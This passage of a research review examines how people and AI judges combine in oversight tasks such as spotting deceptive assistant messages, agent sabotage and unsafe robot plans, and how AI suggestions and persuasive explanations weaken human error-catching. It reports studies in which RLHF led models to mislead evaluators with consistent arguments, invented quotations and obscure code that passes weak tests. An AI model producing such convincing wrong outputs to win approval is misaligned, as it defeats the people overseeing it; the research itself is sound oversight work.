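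The study probably understates how useful people could be. Nearly a fifth of the test items came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, where specialists could correct errors that lay people can't. Most of the datasets were public, so GPT-5-mini may have been trained on some of the answers, which would raise its score and leave people fewer errors to correct. The study also tested only one model, and people might add more or less to a model that makes different mistakes.

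One flaw could have helped the people instead, because the correct answer to every GPQA Diamond question was the first option. A participant who noticed this could have scored well without knowing any science. Xu and colleagues found that people chose the first option 38.2% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions. They take this as a sign of a modest bias towards the first option, but the comparison can't separate bias from knowledge, because the first option was always correct on GPQA Diamond.

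## A test on eight datasets of safety judgements

In the test by Xu and colleagues, the AI was 19 points more accurate than the people's majority vote, so people had few chances to correct it. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a test on tasks where people and AI were almost equally accurate. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items about unsafe plans by AI agents, deception, bias, values and facts. People and AI often made different mistakes, but the assistance and routing methods achieved little of the possible gain.

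### Finding tasks that AI has not mastered

Shi and colleagues screened candidate datasets by testing a model on 100 to 200 items from each, and found many too easy. The model scored 95.8% at detecting backdoors in programs and 96% on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset about AI exploiting flawed scoring. On OS-Harm, which covers harmful actions by AI agents on a computer, it scored between 82% and 98%. The researchers also rejected datasets whose reference answers came from an AI judge that nobody had checked, and some that they couldn't obtain.

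They removed two more datasets after accepting them. One consisted of puzzles that were unrealistic and took raters too long, and the other overlapped with a dataset they kept.

Three people judged each item without assistance, and three others judged it with each of two kinds of assistance. Their most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which answered each item five times. The table shows results for unassisted people and Sonnet on the 3,163 test items. The researchers used the other 794 items to fit routing rules.

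| Dataset | What the judge has to do | Test items | Human vote | Sonnet | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Mark four answers to a question about a culture as true or false | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| SafeAgentBench | Decide whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Attune | Pick the chatbot reply that the user preferred | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% |
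| Liars' Bench | Decide whether an assistant's last message is deceptive | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| FACTS Search | Answer factual questions | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| BBEH-Safety | Solve logic and language puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot an agent sabotaging its task | 106 | about 60% | 68.9% | 84.9% |
| Diff-Aware | Recognise when law or medicine treats groups differently | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
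| All | | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 79.1% |

### How far human and AI errors overlap

Across all 3,957 items, the people's vote was right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people alone were right on 12.7% of items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so a router that always picked the correct judge when either was right would reach 78.0%. If their errors had been unrelated, the people alone would have been right on about 21.7% of items, not 12.7%. Human and AI errors therefore overlap considerably. They overlap less than the errors of two AI models do.

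Shi and colleagues measured this with the correlation between two judges' results, which is 1 if they are right on exactly the same items and 0 if their results are unrelated. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the test items, a perfect router could reach 79.1% accuracy with Sonnet and people, but 74.9% with the two models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall.

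*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a similar pattern with photographs. In that study, 136 people and four AI models judged whether images of the kind used as legal evidence, such as photos of a damaged car, were real or AI-generated. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. The models were similar partly because they shared a bias: all four accepted every genuine photograph and many fake ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. Sonnet and Gemini come from different developers, so two models from the same developer might overlap even more.

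Guessing can also create apparent opportunity, as it may have on SHADE-Arena in Xu and colleagues' test. On Attune and Liars' Bench, both people and Sonnet scored close to 50% on two-way questions. These two datasets supplied about 125 of the 382 test items on which people could have corrected Sonnet, so some of the opportunity may be due to luck.

### What people noticed and the AI missed

Some disagreements clearly followed a pattern. Liars' Bench includes reports by a trading agent that has received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 of these reports deceptive when people judged them correctly, while people wrongly called only two deceptive when Sonnet judged them correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

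People were also more cautious than Sonnet about robot tasks. When the instructions named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people correctly accepted. A developer might get some of the benefit of adding people by instructing Sonnet to refuse more often. Gemini was better than Sonnet at spotting unsafe tasks, and people corrected it on only 20 of them.

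On CulturalBench, the disagreements came from the answer format. Raters could mark any number of the four answers as true, but 93% of questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, only the people were right in 96 cases and only Sonnet was right in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, only the people were right in 20 cases and only Sonnet was right in 133.

A router could therefore use Sonnet's answer except when Sonnet marks several options as true. On these figures, that would get 73 more items right, or six points on CulturalBench. Shi and colleagues found the pattern after comparing the answers with the key, so it would need testing on new questions. Telling Sonnet that usually only one option is true might work just as well, without any people.

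### Assistance made people repeat more of the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues adapted both of their assistance methods from Xu and colleagues. In one method, candidate answers, Sonnet offered up to three answers, each with a short reason. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study had favoured the first suggestion, so Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence.

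With subtasks, Gemini again split each item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest blank. This time it also had to state the overall goal and explain how each subtask related to it. People could edit its answers and review the final response.

The table compares people with the model that assisted them. The figures in its second, fourth and fifth rows follow from the reported results.

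| | Sonnet: unassisted people | Sonnet: candidate answers | Gemini: unassisted people | Gemini: subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where the AI is right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Human accuracy where the AI is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

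Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, but people corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes. Assisted people also did worse on detailed plans that a robot should refuse because they are unsafe. People judged 89.7% of these plans correctly without assistance, 81.2% when shown candidate answers and 84.9% when given subtasks. Assisted people did better on the safe plans.

Subtasks did produce complementarity with Gemini by the usual definition. On the test items, assisted people scored 66.5%, against 64.6% for unassisted people and 64.9% for Gemini. However, assisted people's advantage over Gemini came entirely from CulturalBench, where unassisted people already beat Gemini by four points. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, so a developer with access to both models would have done slightly better by using Sonnet alone.

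Results also varied widely between datasets. Both methods improved accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 points, because the AI was much better than people at that task. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on FACTS Search by 26.3 points, probably because the assistants couldn't search the web. Raters were choosing between answers that Sonnet gave from memory to questions that usually require a search. Without this dataset, candidate answers would have raised overall accuracy by about one point.

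The AI judges could search the web on FACTS Search and CulturalBench, so their answers there may have differed from the ones raters saw. This makes "items the AI got wrong" an imperfect measure of how often people followed bad advice, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. Unassisted people corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors, about 160 of them on these two datasets and 340 on the other six. People with candidate answers corrected about 280, which is fewer than 340 even if all of them were on the other six.

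Offering alternatives didn't help people much when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. When another candidate was correct, raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune. Without assistance, people were right on about 28% and 36% of the test items that Sonnet got wrong on these datasets. Since raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, its reasons for the wrong answer were probably more persuasive than its reasons for the correct one.

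The subtask method left people with little to do on some tasks. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. People mostly reviewed Gemini's answers instead of contributing their own.

### What the assisted raters saw

Shi and colleagues looked in detail at individual items, including some where assistance had changed people's answers most. In one item, a trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips. It tells its manager that it considered the tips but did not act on them directly. The reference label is "not deceptive" because the agent disclosed the tips, and all three unassisted raters gave the same answer.

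Sonnet's first candidate answer was that the message was deceptive because it obscured the real reason for the trade. The second was that it wasn't deceptive, because the agent had partly disclosed the tips. All three assisted raters chose the first, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this item to a person, but only an unassisted person would have given the answer that matches the label. The label is debatable, since someone could reasonably call a partial disclosure deceptive.

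Another conversation has a clearer contradiction. An assistant assumes a user is male when giving a statistic about eating disorders, then claims to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet was 95% confident that the message was truthful and listed the correct reading only as an alternative. Two of the three assisted raters accepted the wrong answer.

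Subtasks could guide people towards a wrong conclusion one step at a time. In an Attune item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. The first reply addresses this worry, and the second begins with generic reassurance. The user preferred the first, as did all three unassisted raters. Gemini's subtasks were to judge which reply offered more empathetic validation and which was better overall, and Gemini had already chosen the second for both. All three assisted raters chose the second, after spending longer on the item than the unassisted raters did.

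One FACTS Search item asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly by itself, but the interface showed only its subtasks. The three assisted raters each relied on a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director. One of the three unassisted raters found the right one.

The researchers rejected another apparent example of over-reliance after reading it. People had accepted the AI's verdict that a SHADE-Arena agent was suspicious, and the agent had in fact leaked data. The label seems to record whether the sabotage succeeded, a problem that also affected Xu and colleagues' test. Some apparent mistakes by people and AI on this dataset may therefore be correct judgements.

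### Routing by confidence

To find out when a router should use the human answer, Shi and colleagues tested four confidence signals: the AI's stated confidence, the agreement among its five answers, and two measures of how widely those answers were spread. They tried three rules for using these signals:

- Choose whichever of the human and AI answers has the higher confidence.
- Choose the human answer when the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
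- Use both confidences to predict whether each answer is right, and choose the more promising one.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, signal, rescaling and human-AI pairing. For each one, they chose the rule that performed best on the test items, which biases the comparison in favour of routing. On average, routing still scored 0.3 points below the better single source.

This average gives small datasets as much weight as large ones. On all the test items together, the best routing rule for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, significantly more than the 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The net gain was about 29 items, compared with 382 on which people could have corrected Sonnet. FACTS Search and CulturalBench together had a net gain of about 30 items, while gains and losses on the other six datasets almost cancelled out. Routing therefore produced a little complementarity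 on factual questions but no clear benefit on the rest.

### Why better calibration didn't help

The researchers rescaled the AI's confidences to match its accuracy more closely. This reduced the calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09 when all datasets were pooled, but within individual datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. For example, if an AI reports 65% confidence on every item in two equally large datasets and is right on 85% of one and 45% of the other, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but is off by 20 points on each dataset.

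Routing depends instead on discrimination. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance, and the AUROC of agreement among the human raters was 0.64. The models' figures are near the bottom of the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports for factual questions. That paper estimates that a model needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 to withhold most of its errors without losing many correct answers.

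Confidence can be even less informative when models check their own work. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 models on four datasets and found that their average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when their self-evaluations were right than when they were wrong.

On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and people were right, so agreement among its repeated answers didn't reveal the error. The first rule kept Sonnet's answer because it also chose the AI in a tie. Across SafeAgentBench, Liars' Bench and SHADE-Arena, this rule and the routers that read the question all missed the same corrections in about 59% of the cases where a human could have corrected the AI. On the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% of possible corrections were missed by all of them.

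Finding the AI's errors is also not enough, because people may get the same items wrong. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the same problem in routing between a small and a large language model, where both fail on the hardest questions. On a set of mathematics problems, difficulty was barely better than chance at predicting which ones only the large model would solve (AUROC 0.522).

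Some designs don't account for this problem. The cost calculation in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, counts an AI error as caught whenever the system sends it to a human reviewer. Trained moderators may catch most such errors, but the lay people in Shi and colleagues' test were right on only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong.

### Combining routing with assistance

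Combining the two methods removed most of the benefits of assistance but kept some of the harm. A router uses the AI's answer on most items, so it gains little when assisted people agree with the AI's correct answers, but it loses accuracy when they stop correcting the AI's mistakes. On items Sonnet got wrong, the router was 7.2 points less accurate with people who had seen candidate answers than with unassisted people. The corresponding loss with subtasks and Gemini was 1.7 points, within the margin of error.

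People given subtasks also reported higher confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. Across the items tested, the combination with assisted people scored 0.5 points lower than the one with unassisted people, although chance could explain this difference.

### Signals from inside the model

The AI's internal activations might contain information that its answers don't. Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internals are openly available. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take these activations as input, to predict whether the model's answer was right. They also trained a version of the model to judge its own answers from the question, its reasoning and its conclusion. Finally, they estimated the model's uncertainty by sampling many slightly different versions of its trained weights. None of these methods consistently beat the better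 single source across the datasets.

The trained confidence estimator showed some promise. On items from Xu and colleagues' test, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for agreement among five answers, a difference within the margin of error. On two deception datasets, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement. It also needed only one answer from the model instead of five, and it was most useful where the model repeated the same mistake. An estimator trained to predict whether a person would be right reached only 0.61, so human errors may be harder to predict than the model's.

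The researchers trained another probe directly on items where they knew whether people or Qwen had been right. It used only the question, before Qwen had answered. It sent 95.8% of items to people, who were much more accurate than Qwen overall. This routing got 13 more of about 3,150 items right than people alone did. A model's success may be difficult to predict before it answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50 before it answered and 0.79 afterwards.

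The researchers also asked GPT-5.4-mini to read each question and choose between people and itself. They gave it written rules based on where people had done better in Xu and colleagues' test. For example, people should get questions they could answer with a web search and conversations that might involve social manipulation. Averaged over the datasets, this method scored about one point below the AI alone. On Liars' Bench it scored about five points above the AI but below people alone, and on CulturalBench it scored about seven points below the AI.

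GPT-5.4-mini also applied the rules inconsistently. Adding examples to its instructions changed whether it kept a logic puzzle or sent it to people in 20 of 54 cases. It described the same puzzles as formal reasoning when it kept them and as careful execution when it sent them to people.

### Two errors in the measurements

Shi and colleagues found two faults in the data processing that had distorted the comparison between assisted and unassisted people. The first added extra voters to the unassisted condition in FACTS Search. Ratings from before the researchers built their platform had no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted them as unassisted. The researchers fixed this by excluding all the older ratings.

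The second was the program that discarded about a quarter of the unassisted ratings on CulturalBench because it accepted replies written as "1: TRUE" but rejected others such as "1. TRUE". If the losses were spread evenly, only about 41% of questions would have kept all three unassisted votes.

A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 CulturalBench ratings. In another 286 replies, people had listed only the answers they thought were true, and the researchers treated the rest as false. This is sensible, but it means the corrected data still depend partly on the researchers' judgement. They recommend testing the whole process in advance and checking how many ratings remain in each condition.

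### Differences between the groups

Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. This matters most on SafeAgentBench, where only 11 people gave all the unassisted ratings, about 175 each. The subtask condition had 43 people, who rated about 45 items each. A few unusually careful raters, or the extra practice, could explain part of the unassisted group's advantage on unsafe plans.

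Differences in ability are a less likely explanation for the main result. A weaker group would normally do worse whether the AI was right or wrong, but assisted people did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong. The pattern held for both methods. When the researchers weighted all eight datasets equally, individual accuracy where the AI was wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtasks. People probably moved towards the AI's answers, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

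The test can't show which kind of assistance is better, because Sonnet provided all the candidate answers and Gemini all the subtasks. It is also unclear how much outside help the unassisted people had. Only the SafeAgentBench instructions clearly prohibited outside help, and the researchers don't know who searched the web.

Other researchers can't yet check these possibilities. Shi and colleagues published the code for their rating platform but kept the human ratings private to protect participants' anonymity. Anyone testing a new router on the same items will have to collect the human judgements again.

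## Convincing errors, over-reliance and ways to reduce it

In Shi and colleagues' test, people corrected about 40% fewer of an AI's mistakes after seeing its suggestions. Researchers had already seen this kind of over-reliance with older decision aids. They mostly attribute it to people saving effort, fluent explanations and the influence of the first answer a person sees.

### Why people follow a wrong AI

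People tend to avoid checking an explanation step by step because it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. This can be sensible. If an AI is right on 90% of items and a careful check takes several minutes, following it gives a good score for little effort. But an overseer's job is to catch the 10% that the AI gets wrong.

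Language models also add supporting detail to almost every answer, which can make a wrong answer look well researched. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. One participant said the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it. Kim and colleagues think models write this way partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer answers.

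Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Bansal and colleagues found signs of it in how people described their own methods. More people started from the AI's recommendation when it appeared on the text they had to judge, while more worked out their own answer first and then checked it against the AI's when the recommendation appeared in a separate panel. The two layouts were used for different tasks, so layout may not fully explain the difference.

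### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

An explanation could reduce over-reliance, because a person who sees bad reasoning can reject the answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this with three tasks. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. All the assisted participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

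Showing people the AI's answer and confidence produced complementarity on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% and people with the AI scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant change, and explanations written by a person instead of the AI didn't help either. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

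Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about five points even where the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors on these reviews without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught people to be wary of the AI and its explanations.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect with explanations written by a language model. The study used 200 claims, half of them false, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. A search program retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and ChatGPT used them to explain why the claim was true or false. Five groups of 16 people then judged 20 claims each. The overall figures in the last two rows follow from the separate results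 for right and wrong explanations.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

Explanations and passages look equally good in the first column, but people took only 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. When the explanation was wrong, however, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably weren't telling them apart. Many said the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

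The groups were small, so the fall from 49% without help to 35% with an explanation could partly be chance. But it is consistent with the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, in which people did better with evidence alone than with the AI's reasoning and verdicts added. None of the five groups achieved complementarity, because none beat ChatGPT's own verdicts, which were right on 78% of the claims.

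### Outputs that training has made persuasive

ChatGPT's wrong explanations in that experiment were accidental. Training could make such errors more common, because developers often train models on human approval, and people also approve of errors that convince them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts people's ratings, as in CriticGPT's training.

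In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after the model was trained with RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories, each with two possible answers, and argued for its choice. For this task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. A second model wrote programs. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded this model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

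The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each question and could look at the story. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
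| Change in outputs that were correct | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Human error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real performance hardly changed, but people approved more of their outputs and judged them less accurately. In the first column, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since evaluators spent slightly longer on average on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and tested them a little more thoroughly.

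Wen and colleagues found that before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented or selective quotations were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of all the tests for its problem. The program written before training had passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

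The reward appears to be the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, correctness improved and people approved far fewer additional errors. They also tried a detector based on the model's internal activations. It had found almost all the bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it was little better than chance on the errors RLHF produced.

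### A dispute about the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the story model had little chance to learn correct answers, so training could improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness. The reward models received none of the story, and the model in training received only the beginning, which left between 86% and 88% of the questions unanswerable.

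Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so their result doesn't show how convincing the remaining errors would be.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that training programs commonly shorten long inputs. They left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to read a long source. Some oversight does work this way, but leaving out the story makes the results evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, and weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

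The programming result is less affected. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. A separate weakness is that its target, passing two easy tests, is cruder than a human rating. Both models were also small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. It is therefore still unclear how much harder commercial training makes it to see errors.

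Even so, the programming experiment shows that people can lose their value as judges without getting worse at judging, because training a model can leave mainly the errors they miss. Human accuracy measured on an earlier model's errors would then overestimate how well people catch the trained model's errors.

### Persuasion by current models

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. This seems to be mainly because the AI supplied more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

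These experiments measured persuasion, so they don't establish that a judge who can check evidence would accept more false answers. A persuasive AI might be arguing for the truth, and in a debate the other side has an equally persuasive advocate. But any judge with limited time can miss errors in a long answer. If one of an answer's ten factual claims is false, a judge who has time to check three at random will find the false one 30% of the time. Limiting the answer to its three most important claims would let the judge check them all, which suggests that developers should restrict the length of an AI's answers to a judge as well as their content.

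### When reducing over-reliance improves accuracy

Most remedies make people slower to accept the AI's answers in general, so they reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Let c be the share of items the AI gets right, g the gain in human accuracy where the AI is wrong, and l the loss where it is right:

change in accuracy = g × (1 − c) − l × c

The change is positive when c is less than g / (g + l). The table applies this condition to three alternatives to showing people the AI's explanation immediately. The five-point loss in the last row follows from the published averages.

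| Alternative | Study | g | l | Improves accuracy if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | Si and colleagues | 19 points | 8 points | 70% of the time |
| Explanations for both sides | Si and colleagues | 21 points | 14 points | 60% of the time |
| A delay, a request or a first answer before the explanation | Buçinca and colleagues | 19 points | about 5 points | 79% of the time |

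These limits are rough, but the first is close to the 74% at which evidence alone and fuller assistance did equally well in the DeepMind study. They suggest using such remedies selectively. If an AI judge is right on 95% of the items where it is confident and 60% of the rest, the remedies would lower accuracy on the first group and raise or at least maintain it on the second. A developer who cares much more about missed errors than about false alarms might still want to use them on all items.

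### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer can't be their starting point. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two related ones, one that made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only if they asked. They call all three cognitive forcing functions because the designs interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

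The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of cases. It explained its suggested replacements by how many carbohydrates they would save and how similar they would taste.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
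| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs undid just under half of the damage the AI's mistakes caused, but did not change overall accuracy. People were still much less accurate than the AI alone. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

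People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI less or liked using it less tended to do better on its mistakes. A team that chose its review tool by asking reviewers which they preferred might therefore choose the worst one. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Accuracy among the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

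Unlike the other two designs, deciding first also keeps the person's independent answer, which a router can use. It takes more time, because reviewers have to work through every item themselves before the AI can help.

### Arguments for both sides

When people see an explanation for each possible answer, they can't simply accept the only one they are given. Si and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong. But it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right, because people had to choose between two arguments and the wrong one could be convincing.

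One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and correctly wrote that he was fifth when arguing against it. A reader without the source would have had difficulty telling which was right. People mostly decided by which side sounded stronger. In about a quarter of cases, they relied instead on the fact that both explanations reached the same conclusion, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. A more capable model would probably provide that clue less often.

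Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance with adaptive explanations, which covered only the AI's preferred answer when its confidence was high and the two most likely answers when it was low. People became less willing to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI's answer didn't tell them which answer was right, and they also had to find errors the AI had made with high confidence.

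In a more recent test by Shi and colleagues, seeing alternatives didn't prevent over-reliance either. But debates have worked better for people who can't look up the facts themselves.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources give people something to check the AI's answer against, and contradictions are a sign that they should check it. After their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues tested both in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

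Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so they reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. However, sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this is weaker, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions occurred naturally, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. But Si and colleagues also found that when people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false and then gave details that confirmed it.

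Reviewers can't reliably use contradictions to catch the errors of a model trained on approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers became harder to spot partly because the model's arguments became more consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest having a program highlight contradictions for the reviewer, but that would help only while the model still produces them.

Sources are more robust, provided that they exist and people read them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on links, and others in which AI search tools cited sources that didn't support their statements. The search can also miss necessary evidence. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of Si and colleagues' claims when the retrieved passages contained all the evidence and on 67.6% when they didn't, and people's accuracy fell too.

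Adding sources to an explanation doesn't necessarily get people to use them either. Si and colleagues' participants spent 2.7 minutes per claim when they had both an explanation and passages, slightly longer than with passages alone. They were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. That gap is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to think passages cancel the influence of a wrong explanation.

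### Stated uncertainty

If an AI reports how confident it is, people can focus on the items it is likely to get wrong. This worked on Bansal and colleagues' reviews because, in each set of 50, the AI made seven of its eight errors on the 25 reviews where it was less confident. A participant could accept its answers on the other 25 and miss only one error. Some participants described rules like this, such as trusting the AI whenever its confidence was above 85%.

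Confidence helps much less when it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, as on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks. The DeepMind study's results suggest that it may even make wrong answers more persuasive. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a message that appeared when the AI was unsure made no significant difference to people who already saw its explanation.

How a model expresses uncertainty also affects whether people rely on it appropriately. Kim and colleagues cite tests in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of an answer or had the model state its doubts, and only some versions helped. If every answer contained words such as "probably", people would learn to ignore them. A reviewer who sees a low confidence score on a specific claim knows what to look up.

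### Teaching people where the AI fails

For instance, reviewers who know that an AI often misreads dates can check its dates and trust it on other things. This would avoid the general distrust that causes under-reliance. Feedback might teach reviewers such patterns, which would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that results were better in studies that gave feedback.

If the AI's errors follow no clear pattern, people may learn only that it is unreliable. One participant in Bansal and colleagues' study stopped taking the AI's advice on book reviews after two mistakes, even though it was right on 84% of them. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law school questions. People lost little accuracy by ignoring it on book reviews, where they were about as accurate as the AI, but they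 would lose much more by ignoring a stronger one.

The effects of training may also fade when people are busy. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on doctors in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than courses on common reasoning errors did. Training and prompts could be combined, for example by adding a question about dates to the review form whenever an answer contains a date.

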